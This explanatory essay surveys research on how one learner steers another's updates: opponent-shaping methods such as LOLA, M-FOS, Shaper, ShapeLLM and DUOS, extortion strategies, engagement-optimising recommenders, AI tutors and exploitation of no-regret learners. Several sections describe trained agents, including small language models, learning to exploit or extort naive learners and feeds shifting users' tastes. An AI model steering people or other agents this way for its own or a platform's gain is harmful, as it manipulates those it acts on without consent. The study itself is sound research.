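# When shaping what another learner learns becomes manipulation

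## What does it mean to steer another learner's updates?

A learner is any person or program whose beliefs, preferences or behaviour change with experience, such as a student or a game-playing program that adjusts itself after every match. Few learners choose all of their own experience. An opponent, a video feed or a teacher supplies some of it, and so influences what the learner becomes. People have long worried about this influence between humans. Since the late 2010s, machine learning researchers have also studied it between programs, and the same questions now arise when a program supplies the experience and a person learns from it.

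Most of this work fits one line:

new state = U(old state, experience)

The *learner state* is what learning changes, either a program's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a person's beliefs, preferences and habits. The *update rule*, U, is how the learner turns new experience into a changed state. A *steerer* is an agent or system whose choices affect what the learner learns. The steerer usually has no direct access to the state, so it influences the state by choosing part of the experience that U acts on.

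*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines almost exactly this map for games between programs, and the map fits very different learners. The state can be the parameters of a neural network, which change in small steps towards more reward. It can also be a set of probabilities. In a hidden-role game, where players must work out who is on whose side, an observer holds a belief about another player's role and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. A player who knows this can pick moves that make the true role easier or harder to guess.

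Nobody can directly observe a person's update rule, U. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues turned three effects from psychology into candidate update rules. They imagined Alice, who dislikes sports, using a feed that keeps showing her sports clips. Under mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, each clip moves her taste a fixed fraction of the way towards what it shows. If the fraction is one tenth, and her taste starts at 0 on a scale where the clips sit at 1, ten clips bring her to about 0.65. Under operant conditioning, her liking depends on whether each clip was better or worse than she expected, so ten disappointing clips would put her off sports further. Under hedonic adaptation, her taste drifts back to where it started whatever the feed does. Curmei and colleagues say their formulas need empirical validation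 before anyone applies them to a real system, which is a good reason to distrust any precise forecast of what a feed will do to its users.

### A case where one can do the sums

When the learner is a program, we can write U down. Many of the programs discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To improve the policy, the program changes its parameters by a small step along the *gradient*, the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

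The usual test bed is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a version in which both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. So if a learner cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the learner earns 1 + 3q − p a round on average.

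One of the simplest possible learners has a single number, p, as its state. It starts with p at 0.5 and, after each long match, moves p by a tenth of the gradient. It is also a *naive learner*, which *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that treats the opponent's policy as fixed when computing its own update. Against an opponent that ignores what the learner does, raising p only costs the learner money. The gradient is −1, so p falls to 0.4, then 0.3, and eventually to 0.

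If the opponent instead copies the learner's previous move, q equals p over a long match, the learner's average reward becomes 1 + 2p, and the gradient is +2. So p rises to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1. The learner had the same update rule and starting state both times, so the opponent's behavior determined whether it learned to defect or cooperate.

### Acting for the sake of what the other will learn

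An opponent can affect what a learner *does now* without changing the learner's state. For example, if the learner's policy is to cooperate whenever the other player has just cooperated, one cooperative move leads it to cooperate in the next round. A shoe advert has the same kind of effect when someone who already wanted the shoes clicks on it.

Any opponent also affects what the learner *learns*, because its moves are part of the experience that goes into U. Even an opponent that chooses its moves by tossing a coin does this, so it requires no skill or aim.

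Choosing moves *because of* what the learner will learn is different, as the copying opponent shows. In the first match, with p at 0.5, an opponent that always defects earns 2.5 a round and the copier earns only 2.0. As the learner updates, the defector's earnings fall to 2.2 and then 1.9 over the next two matches, while the copier's rise to 2.4 and then 2.8. Of these two strategies, defection is better for an opponent whose training counts only one or two matches, and copying is better if it counts the total over three or more. Copying overtakes defection only because p changes, and if p stayed at 0.5, defection would earn more in every match.

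Under that last test, "because" means that the steerer's choice would not have been the best one if the learner had been unable to learn. This definition needs no theory of machine intentions. Training an agent to account for how its actions change what other agents learn is called *opponent shaping*. Sane and colleagues split such an agent's gradient into a direct term, which is the payoff from changing the agent's own behaviour while the learner's state is fixed, and a shaping term, which is the payoff that comes through the change in the learner's state. A naive learner leaves out the shaping term.

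The same distinction appears outside games. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) study predictive models that change the behaviour they predict. For example, a video site might predict that a visitor will like a clip, display it prominently and so get the click. A platform can improve its predictions by fitting people as they are, or it can move people towards behaviour that better serves its objectives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

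A platform that only retrains on the latest data may still change its users' behaviour considerably without trying to. It can settle on a model that best fits the behaviour that model caused, a situation Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. Choosing a model by anticipating how users will react is a different practice, though an outsider who watched only the users might struggle to tell the two apart.

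### Games, feeds and tutors

Three kinds of system recur in the research, and they differ most in what the steerer's training rewards and whether the learner wanted to change.

| Case | Who steers | What changes in the learner | What training rewards | Did the learner ask to be changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agents | A program that plays repeatedly against another learning program | Parameters, and through them the policy | The steerer's own total reward across many of the other program's updates | No |
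| Recommender systems | A model that ranks posts, films or products | Tastes and habits, sometimes beliefs | Engagement now, and signs that the user will come back | Mostly no: users ask for something to watch or read |
| AI tutors | A language model in conversation with a student | Beliefs and skills | Scores for the quality of the teaching, often with simulated students | Yes, within the subject |

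None of these steerers trains directly on whether the learner ends up better off. The recommender is the least clear case. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest tries to increase return visits. Its ideal objective adds up a user's future return visits over the paths that the recommendations and the "user dynamics" jointly produce. A system that fully maximised this objective would be rewarded for any change in a user that brought them back.

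Pinterest deployed something more modest. It gives its ranking models extra reward for recommendations that lead to saves, downloads and deeper browsing within a session, because deep engagement correlates with later visits in its data. Wang and colleagues call part of that evidence observational rather than causal, though their live trials showed gains in engagement and retention. Netflix does something similar. The ranking model in *GenRec* (2026) is trained on proxies for long-term member satisfaction, which give more weight to viewing that encourages members to return or explore more of the catalogue.

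There is a decent case for these longer horizons. Wang and colleagues adopt theirs partly because optimizing for immediate clicks could make the service worse for users over time. But a return visit looks the same in the data whether the service met an existing taste or created a new one, so a reward for return visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

When the learner is a tutor's student, the update rule can be explicit in the training software. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a tutor on a simulated student whose mastery of each piece of knowledge is an explicit state. The simulator revises that state after each exchange, partly according to what the tutor said. A judge model then scores the finished dialogue on eight dimensions, including accuracy, guidance, emotional support and not leaking the answer. All eight scores rate the conversation, and a student can have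 an excellent conversation but remember little of it a month later. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) acknowledges that real learning shows up in a delayed test, and that every student response in its own tutor's training came from a language model.

That second tutor also learns to withhold information, which it must do because it could otherwise raise the student's success rate by handing over the solution. Most people would be alarmed by a feed that hid what its users wanted to know in order to change how they think, but the same conduct is ordinary good practice in a tutor. This suggests that a list of forbidden tactics will do little to distinguish manipulation from teaching.

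### Changed, compared with what?

A steerer changes a learner if the learner develops differently than it would have without the steerer. The development that would have happened without the steerer is the *baseline*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this exact by imagining an AI system that always does nothing. A person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would still change, and they could follow many paths, each with some probability. The system influences the person if it produces a different distribution of paths.

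Game experiments can measure a baseline directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each a round. When an opponent-shaping agent replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and the remaining naive learner earned 0.10. Shaping therefore reduced the naive learner's payoff by 0.90 a round.

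Even this figure depends on the choice of baseline. The game can't be played without an opponent, so the experimenters compared the shaper with a naive learner in the same position. Had they compared it with an opponent that brought about steady cooperation, the loss would have been 2.90. Choosing a baseline is much harder for a feed, because the alternative could be an empty screen, a list in date order or last year's algorithm. A student without the AI tutor might have had a textbook, a human teacher or nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is difficult to define in practice and defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis. That seems fair, but any claim about how much a system shifted people's views is incomplete until someone names the alternative.

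Even if the baseline is settled, a rule that forbids any departure from it may be too strict. Carroll and colleagues examine a constraint of this kind, which lets a system please its user only in ways that leave the user's natural development unchanged. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

The rule is absurd when applied to teaching, because a tutor could comply only by leaving every student with the beliefs the student would have held anyway. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main thing an educational assistant has to offer, and they put therapy chatbots in the same class. Following the rule also means treating the baseline as harmless, so a tutor could not correct a misconception that a student would otherwise keep for life.

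A weaker rule would forbid only influence that leaves the learner worse off than the baseline. It would forbid the shaper that held its opponent to 0.10, but it would allow some influence that still seems exploitative. For example, a steerer facing the learner with the single number p could cooperate after only half of the learner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. Then q is half of p, and the learner earns 1 + 0.5p. The gradient is still positive, so p climbs to 1 as before. The learner ends up with 1.5 a round, more than the 1 it would have earned against another naive learner, while the steerer earns 3.5.

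Something besides the size and direction of the change must therefore matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much of AI's influence on people as benign or even beneficial, and reserves "manipulate" for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. That is close to ordinary usage, but it is hard to apply to the cases in the table. A game program has no awareness or consent to bypass. A student agrees to be taught, often without knowing the method, and cannot judge the content until after learning it. Someone who opens a feed has agreed to something, though probably not to acquiring new tastes. In all three cases a steerer moves a learner away from a baseline, and hardly anyone would condemn all such steering, so we still need to determine which of it is manipulation.

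## How does one learning program shape another?

Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting against each other. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2017) trained 50 such pairs on a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. The programs could respond to the previous round, so either could have learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The players still lost an average of 1.98 a round, close to the 2 each would lose if both always defected.

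As a remedy, Foerster and colleagues made each program's update account for the other's next update. They named the method LOLA, after the initials of the paper's title.

### Looking one update ahead

Call the shaper player 1 and the learner player 2. Their parameters are θ1 and θ2, and V1 and V2 are the rewards they can expect when they play with those parameters. A naive player 2 adds η∇₂V2 to its parameters, where ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ2 and η is the size of the step. A naive player 1 would change θ1 to increase V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA player instead changes θ1 to increase

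V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇₂V2)

This is player 1's reward after the learner's next step. When the step is small, it is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2) + η ∇₂V2 · ∇₂V1

The added product is the learner's step multiplied by the rate at which that step raises player 1's reward. Player 1 has some control over it, because the learner's gradient ∇₂V2 depends on θ1. Taking the derivative with respect to θ1 gives LOLA's direction of update:

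∇₁V1 + η ∇₂V1 · ∇₁∇₂V2

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V1 is how much player 1 gains from a change in the learner's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V2 is how much player 1 can alter the learner's gradient by changing its own parameters. If either is zero, player 1 has nothing to gain from shaping the learner or no way to do it. The exact derivative has one more term, η ∇₂V2 · ∇₁∇₂V1, because θ1 can also change how much player 1 gains from a given step by the learner. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on the direction of the learner's step.

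The prisoner's dilemma shows what the second term does. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The learner cooperates with probability p. The shaper cooperates with probability a after the learner has cooperated and b after it has defected. Over a long match, the learner's gradient is 3(a − b) − 1, so the learner moves towards cooperation only if a − b is greater than 1/3.

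Suppose p, a and b all start at 0.5 and η is 0.1. A naive player 1 would lower both a and b, with a gradient of −0.5 for each, because cooperating always lowers its payoff. LOLA adds a shaping term. Each unit of p raises the shaper's payoff by 3, and each unit of a raises the learner's gradient by 3, so the term for a is 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9. For b it is −0.9. The total gradients are +0.4 for a and −1.4 for b, so LOLA moves the shaper towards tit-for-tat by making it more cooperative after cooperation and less cooperative after defection.

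When Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA players against each other, 81% of them learned tit-for-tat, and the average reward rose to −1.06, from −1.99 for two naive learners. When a LOLA player was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA player earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. The naive learner did worse than the player shaping it but better than two naive learners did together, so being shaped by LOLA was good for it in this game.

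But LOLA's formula assumes that the other player is naive, so when two LOLA players meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in turn. This works badly in the game of chicken, where each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but they crash if both go straight. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) set the payoff for a crash at −100 for each driver and found that pairs of LOLA players averaged −85.96. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) had already traced LOLA's failures to players pressing forward because they expect the other side to yield. Its more stable method restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.

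### The same steering can help or harm

A game with one number per player is enough to separate the mechanics of shaping from its effect on the learner. Let

V1 = θ2 − θ1²/2 and V2 = θ1θ2 − θ2²/2

Player 1's payoff rises with θ2 and falls as θ1 moves away from zero. The learner does best by setting θ2 equal to θ1, because its gradient is θ1 − θ2. If both players are naive, player 1's gradient is −θ1, so θ1 shrinks to 0 and θ2 follows it. They finish at (0, 0), where both payoffs are zero.

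Now suppose player 1 uses LOLA with η = 0.5. Player 1 gains 1 for each unit increase in θ2, and each unit increase in θ1 raises the learner's gradient by 1, so the shaping term is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The term that LOLA omits is zero in this game. Player 1's total gradient is therefore 0.5 − θ1, which moves θ1 to 0.5, and the learner then moves θ2 to 0.5 as well. At (0.5, 0.5), player 1 earns 0.375 and the learner earns 0.125, so both have gained.

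Subtracting θ1 from the learner's payoff gives V2 = θ1θ2 − θ2²/2 − θ1. The learner cannot change θ1, so its gradient is still θ1 − θ2 and it makes the same updates. The shaper's calculation is also the same, since V2 enters only through the learner's gradient. The players again move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the shaper earns 0.375. But the learner now ends with −0.375, whereas it would have ended with 0 against a naive player.

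Someone who recorded every parameter and update in the two games could not tell them apart. A similar pair can be built from any game where the learner follows its own gradient, because adding or subtracting a term in the learner's payoff that depends only on the shaper's parameters changes the learner's welfare but not how it learns. So to tell whether shaping helps or harms the learner, one has to know the learner's payoffs as well as how the parameters change.

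### Planning across the whole of the learner's training

LOLA stops at θ1 = 0.5 in this game because it counts only one of the learner's steps. A shaper that counted the learner's eventual response, θ2 = θ1, would maximise θ1 − θ1²/2 by moving to θ1 = 1, and would earn 0.5. The learner would earn 0.5 in the first game and −0.5 in the second, so looking further ahead increases both the help and the harm.

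Calculating derivatives through a long series of updates is impractical in most games. Lu and colleagues avoided it with M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats the learner's whole training run as one long outer game. In each move of the outer game, the M-FOS agent chooses a policy for one episode of the ordinary game. The learner updates after the episode, and the agent then chooses again. The agent's score is the sum of its rewards over all the episodes, and a standard trial-and-error algorithm improves its choices over many such training runs. M-FOS needs no formula for the learner's update, because trial and error can reveal which policies produce learners whose behavior earns the agent more reward.

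Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments and let the naive learner update 100 times. M-FOS earned −0.51 a round and the naive learner earned −2.14. In the same tests, LOLA earned −1.30 and the naive learner earned −1.52. A naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, and did worst against M-FOS.

M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the learner was sufficiently cooperative. It then alternated between a mildly rewarding policy and outright defection, so that the learner's policy oscillated without ever settling on defection. M-FOS agents behaved differently when Lu and colleagues trained them against each other, starting with naive opponents and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. These pairs learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes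 the same pattern, in which training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation and training shapers together produces reciprocity.

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the first. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced the two with a single network, Shaper, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the learner's whole training run ends. Shaper can therefore use both what happened earlier in an episode, as tit-for-tat does, and how the learner has changed between episodes. To check that the longer memory mattered, Khan and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma trials in which the learner stopped updating after two episodes. Shaper responded by switching to exploit the now fixed policy and earned −0.8 a round, while a version without memory across episodes earned −1.25.

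Shaper was tested in a grid world where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then meet and play a prisoner's dilemma with the mixture they have collected. Early in the learner's training, Shaper took almost all the coins, especially the defect ones. The learner had only cooperate coins left to pick up, earned some reward by playing with them, and became more cooperative. By the end, Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and the learner earned 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. Shaper helped the learner by removing its options, so judging the influence by its results alone would overlook how Shaper achieved them.

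The same algorithm did the learner considerable harm in the Coin Game, where any coin is worth 1 to the player who takes it but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. There Shaper earned 4.63 and the learner lost 3.35. I would treat this result with more caution than the first,

 because Khan and colleagues found that an experienced player could grab every coin before a newcomer reached it. That stops the newcomer from learning much at all, which is a cruder thing than steering what it learns.

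### Extortion

Some of these shapers rediscovered extortion, a strategy game theorists already knew. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs while remembering only the previous round, a result that *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* restates. In an extortion strategy, this relation favours the player who enforces it. According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, the extortioner's long-term payoff rises by χ, where χ is at least 1, for each unit that the other player's rises.

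The earlier steerer that cooperated after only half of the learner's cooperative moves, and never after a defection, was an extortioner. Over a long match, it will cooperate half as often as its opponent, however complicated the opponent's strategy. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, its gain over mutual defection is therefore five times the opponent's, so χ is 5. The opponent can prevent this gain by defecting, but it then gives up its own.

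The extortioner can increase its payoff by cooperating less often, down to just above a third of the time after a cooperative move. The payoffs then approach 3.67 for the extortioner and 1 for the opponent. No fixed strategy can do better against an opponent that has fully adapted to it, because the opponent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against an opponent that saw each new policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find its best response. M-FOS learned to play approximate extortion and earned −0.71. It did better against the ordinary naive learner because that learner took only one step at a time and never caught up. The naive learner earned −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A learner with low regret, meaning one that does almost as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, could not stay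 below that guarantee for long. Fixed extortion strategies don't depend on the opponent lagging behind, and *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that they also enforced cooperation from people in laboratory games.

Extortion can lead to cooperation when both sides attempt it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt within a single match of 100 rounds. The agents' parameters stay fixed during the match, and they adapt by responding to the growing record of play. The researchers first trained an agent against many random fixed strategies, and it learned to work out which opponent it faced and respond accordingly. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, because an opponent that adapts within a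 match can be steered. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and the pressure each put on the other moved both towards cooperation.

Weis and colleagues got the same outcome from ordinary training, without adding a shaping term. Agents that played half their matches against other learners and half against random fixed strategies ended up cooperating. They ended up in mutual defection when the fixed strategies were removed, or when they could tell from the start whom they faced. A developer could therefore unintentionally produce agents that shape others.

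### Building reciprocity into the update

Advantage Alignment takes a more direct route. A move's *advantage* is how much better it is than the player's average prospects in that situation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that every player learns to increase its own reward, and that opponents choose actions more often the more valuable those actions are to them. A player can then influence its opponent by changing which of the opponent's actions pay well. After some approximation, the whole of the shaping reduces to a change in the advantage that an ordinary learning algorithm uses:

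A\*(t) = A1(t) + βγ · [sum over k < t of γ^(t−k) A1(k)] · A2(t)

Here A1(t) and A2(t) are the two players' advantages at time t, γ discounts events by their distance in time, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If player 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive and the formula reinforces moves that are good for the opponent. If player 1 has recently done worse than expected, the formula reinforces moves that are bad for the opponent.

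Suppose a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +3 for the opponent, with β = 0.5 and discounting ignored. If player 1's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate even though the move leaves it worse off. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −4, and player 1 becomes much less likely to cooperate.

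This looks a lot like tit-for-tat, which is roughly what Duque and colleagues' agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents trained this way also cooperated with a program that always cooperates, although they could have exploited it without risking retaliation. Duque and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the opponent's policy, LOLA's shaping term also consists of products of the two players' advantages.

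The formula works with large networks because it involves no derivatives of the opponent's update. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version for more than two players, which adds a product of this kind for each other player.

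### Language models as shapers and learners

Garcia Segura and colleagues asked whether language models could shape one another through their moves alone. Both players in their experiments were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, each with a small set of added trainable parameters. Each turn, a model read a description of the game and produced a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive learner saw only the previous round. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome, such as how often both had cooperated.

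Their method, ShapeLLM, divides training into trials. In each trial, the two models play five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updates after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes, so its training favours moves that lead the learner to behave in ways that later benefit the shaper. The researchers ran the shaping experiments with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 test games.

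| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a larger reward to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady, which kept the learner cooperating. Finally, the shaper slowly reduced its cooperation until it was taking nearly everything. The shaper's score of 3.96 is above the 3.67 that extortion can get from a fully adapted opponent. The learner could have scored at least 1 by defecting, so, like M-FOS's opponent, it had failed to find its best response.

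The results were very different in the stag hunt. In this game, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer, since a player gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, for 1 each. With a shaper present, every run ended with both players hunting stag. The shaper still pursued only its own reward, but in this game its best outcome was also the learner's best.

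In the last row of the table, the learner's payoffs were those of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers changed only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. The learner's result rose from 0.10 to 2.86. Whether the learner did well or badly from being shaped depended on what the shaper's training rewarded.

To test whether the shaper won simply because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma both still earned 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near zero. In chicken the better-informed player came out ahead, 2.60 to 1.38. But when the researchers changed the tokens that stood for the opponent's moves, which changed how the opponent tended to play at the start, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the opponent 3.00, so the advantage had come from the starting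 behaviour. This control is good but incomplete. The naive learner's count went back to zero after each episode while the shaper's continued through the trial, so the control doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its longer-term reward.

The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt, the order of the actions, and the learner's initial tendency to cooperate. Shaping succeeded each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 whether the learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of learner and adjusted some of its training settings to suit. The results therefore show that one can train a shaper to exploit a given opponent, but not that a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained against.

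Garcia Segura and colleagues also worked at a small scale, using one small model, games with two players and two moves, and single-token actions. Their experiments do not show whether models that could negotiate, make promises or explain themselves would shape each other more effectively or be better at noticing attempts to shape them.

### How much must a shaper know about its opponent?

The methods differ greatly in the information they require, and the trend has been towards less.

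| Method | How it takes account of learning | What it needs from the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Calculates one future update | Parameters, payoffs and update rule |
| M-FOS | Practises over a long series of updates | Current policy in simple games, past play in the Coin Game |
| Shaper | Practises over a long series of updates | Observations made while playing |
| Advantage Alignment | Assumes the opponent favours actions that pay it well | Rewards, to estimate the value of its actions |
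| ShapeLLM | Practises over five updates at a time | Moves |

LOLA can estimate its opponent's parameters from the opponent's moves instead of reading them directly, but it works less well. In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Methods that train the shaper in advance don't need the opponent's parameters, but they do need a supply of learners to train against.

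Sane and colleagues' method works with the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. It improved behaviour in controlled games with partly conflicting interests, but its results in richer hidden-role games depended heavily on how accurately the program estimated future rewards.

DUOS, a method that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, goes furthest so far. They trained an update rule rather than a policy. After each match, a network takes the agent's own record of moves and rewards and its own payoff table as input, then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. It never receives the opponent's parameters, payoffs or update rule. They trained the rule mostly against copies of itself and naive learners, then fixed it and had it play new opponents from a random starting policy.

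In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is the clearest evidence of shaping in any of these experiments. The final policy alone would have led the learner to defect, so its cooperation must have come from how DUOS changed its policy over the matches.

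DUOS and a copy of itself both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. In the Coin Game, DUOS did not learn to shape, and its rule behaved like an ordinary learning algorithm, probably because the researchers had restricted the rule to a simpler form for that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, at least, a naive learner gains little protection by keeping its parameters and payoffs secret, because a shaper that has practised on similar learners can shape it by observing only its moves.

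## Can a learner protect itself from being steered?

A better update rule can give a learner substantial protection from steering, while keeping a naive rule secret helps little. Game theorists have proved limits on how much a steerer can gain from learners whose update rules have particular guarantees, and several of these limits hold even if the steerer knows the rule exactly.

### Regret

A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the single action that was best in hindsight in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does.

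In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up with 0.10 a round. It could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, so its regret was at least 0.9 a round.

A no-regret learner would have escaped fairly quickly. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound for multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that makes an action exponentially more likely the more it would have earned so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and h and the learner has k actions, a suitably tuned version has expected regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n) per round after n rounds. With h = 4 and k = 2, the bound drops below 0.9 after 55 rounds. An algorithm with such a guarantee has to randomise, because an opponent that can predict the learner's next move can make that move the wrong one every time.

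### What a steerer can get by committing

A player's *Stackelberg value* is the most it can get by publicly committing to a strategy, given that the other player then makes its own best response. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version of chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If one driver commits to going straight, the other gets 1 by swerving or −5 by going straight, so the other swerves and the Stackelberg value is 3.

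In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a steerer playing a long game against a no-regret learner can always get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round. The steerer plays its committed strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can choose such responses in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against everything the steerer might play. Without this assumption, the steerer might have no way to break a tie in its favour.

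The steerer may have to wait for its full payoff. Lin and Chen showed in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) that the steerer's payoff can fall short by as much as the square root of the learner's average regret, up to a constant factor. A learner with an average regret of 0.01 might choose something 0.1 worse than its best option a tenth of the time, and each of those choices could reduce the steerer's payoff far more than the learner's.

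### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Many standard no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are *mean-based*. Over a game of T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ if another action would have earned over γT more so far, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. So when T is large, it almost always plays an action that would have earned the most so far, or close to the most.

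Deng and colleagues built a game in which this habit hurts the learner. The steerer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the steerer's payoff first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 0. If the steerer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the steerer loses 2 a round. If the steerer commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 a round, whichever column the learner plays.

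Suppose ε is 0.02, the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The steerer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Steerer | Learner | Totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right | Steerer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 10, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–510 | Bottom | Left | 0, −490, 0 | 0 |
| 511–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −490, 0, 0 | 980 |

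During the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Middle falls 500 behind. Once the steerer switches to Bottom, Middle is the best reply and gains 1 a round, but it takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. Left loses its lead in ten rounds. From then on, Right, the column that gives the steerer 2, has the highest total or ties for it.

The steerer averages 0.98 a round. Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan earns about 1 a round against any mean-based learner if the game is long enough. The learner earns 0 in total. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Middle or Right, and −490 by always playing Left, so its regret is zero. It met the no-regret standard, and the steerer still earned far more than the Stackelberg value.

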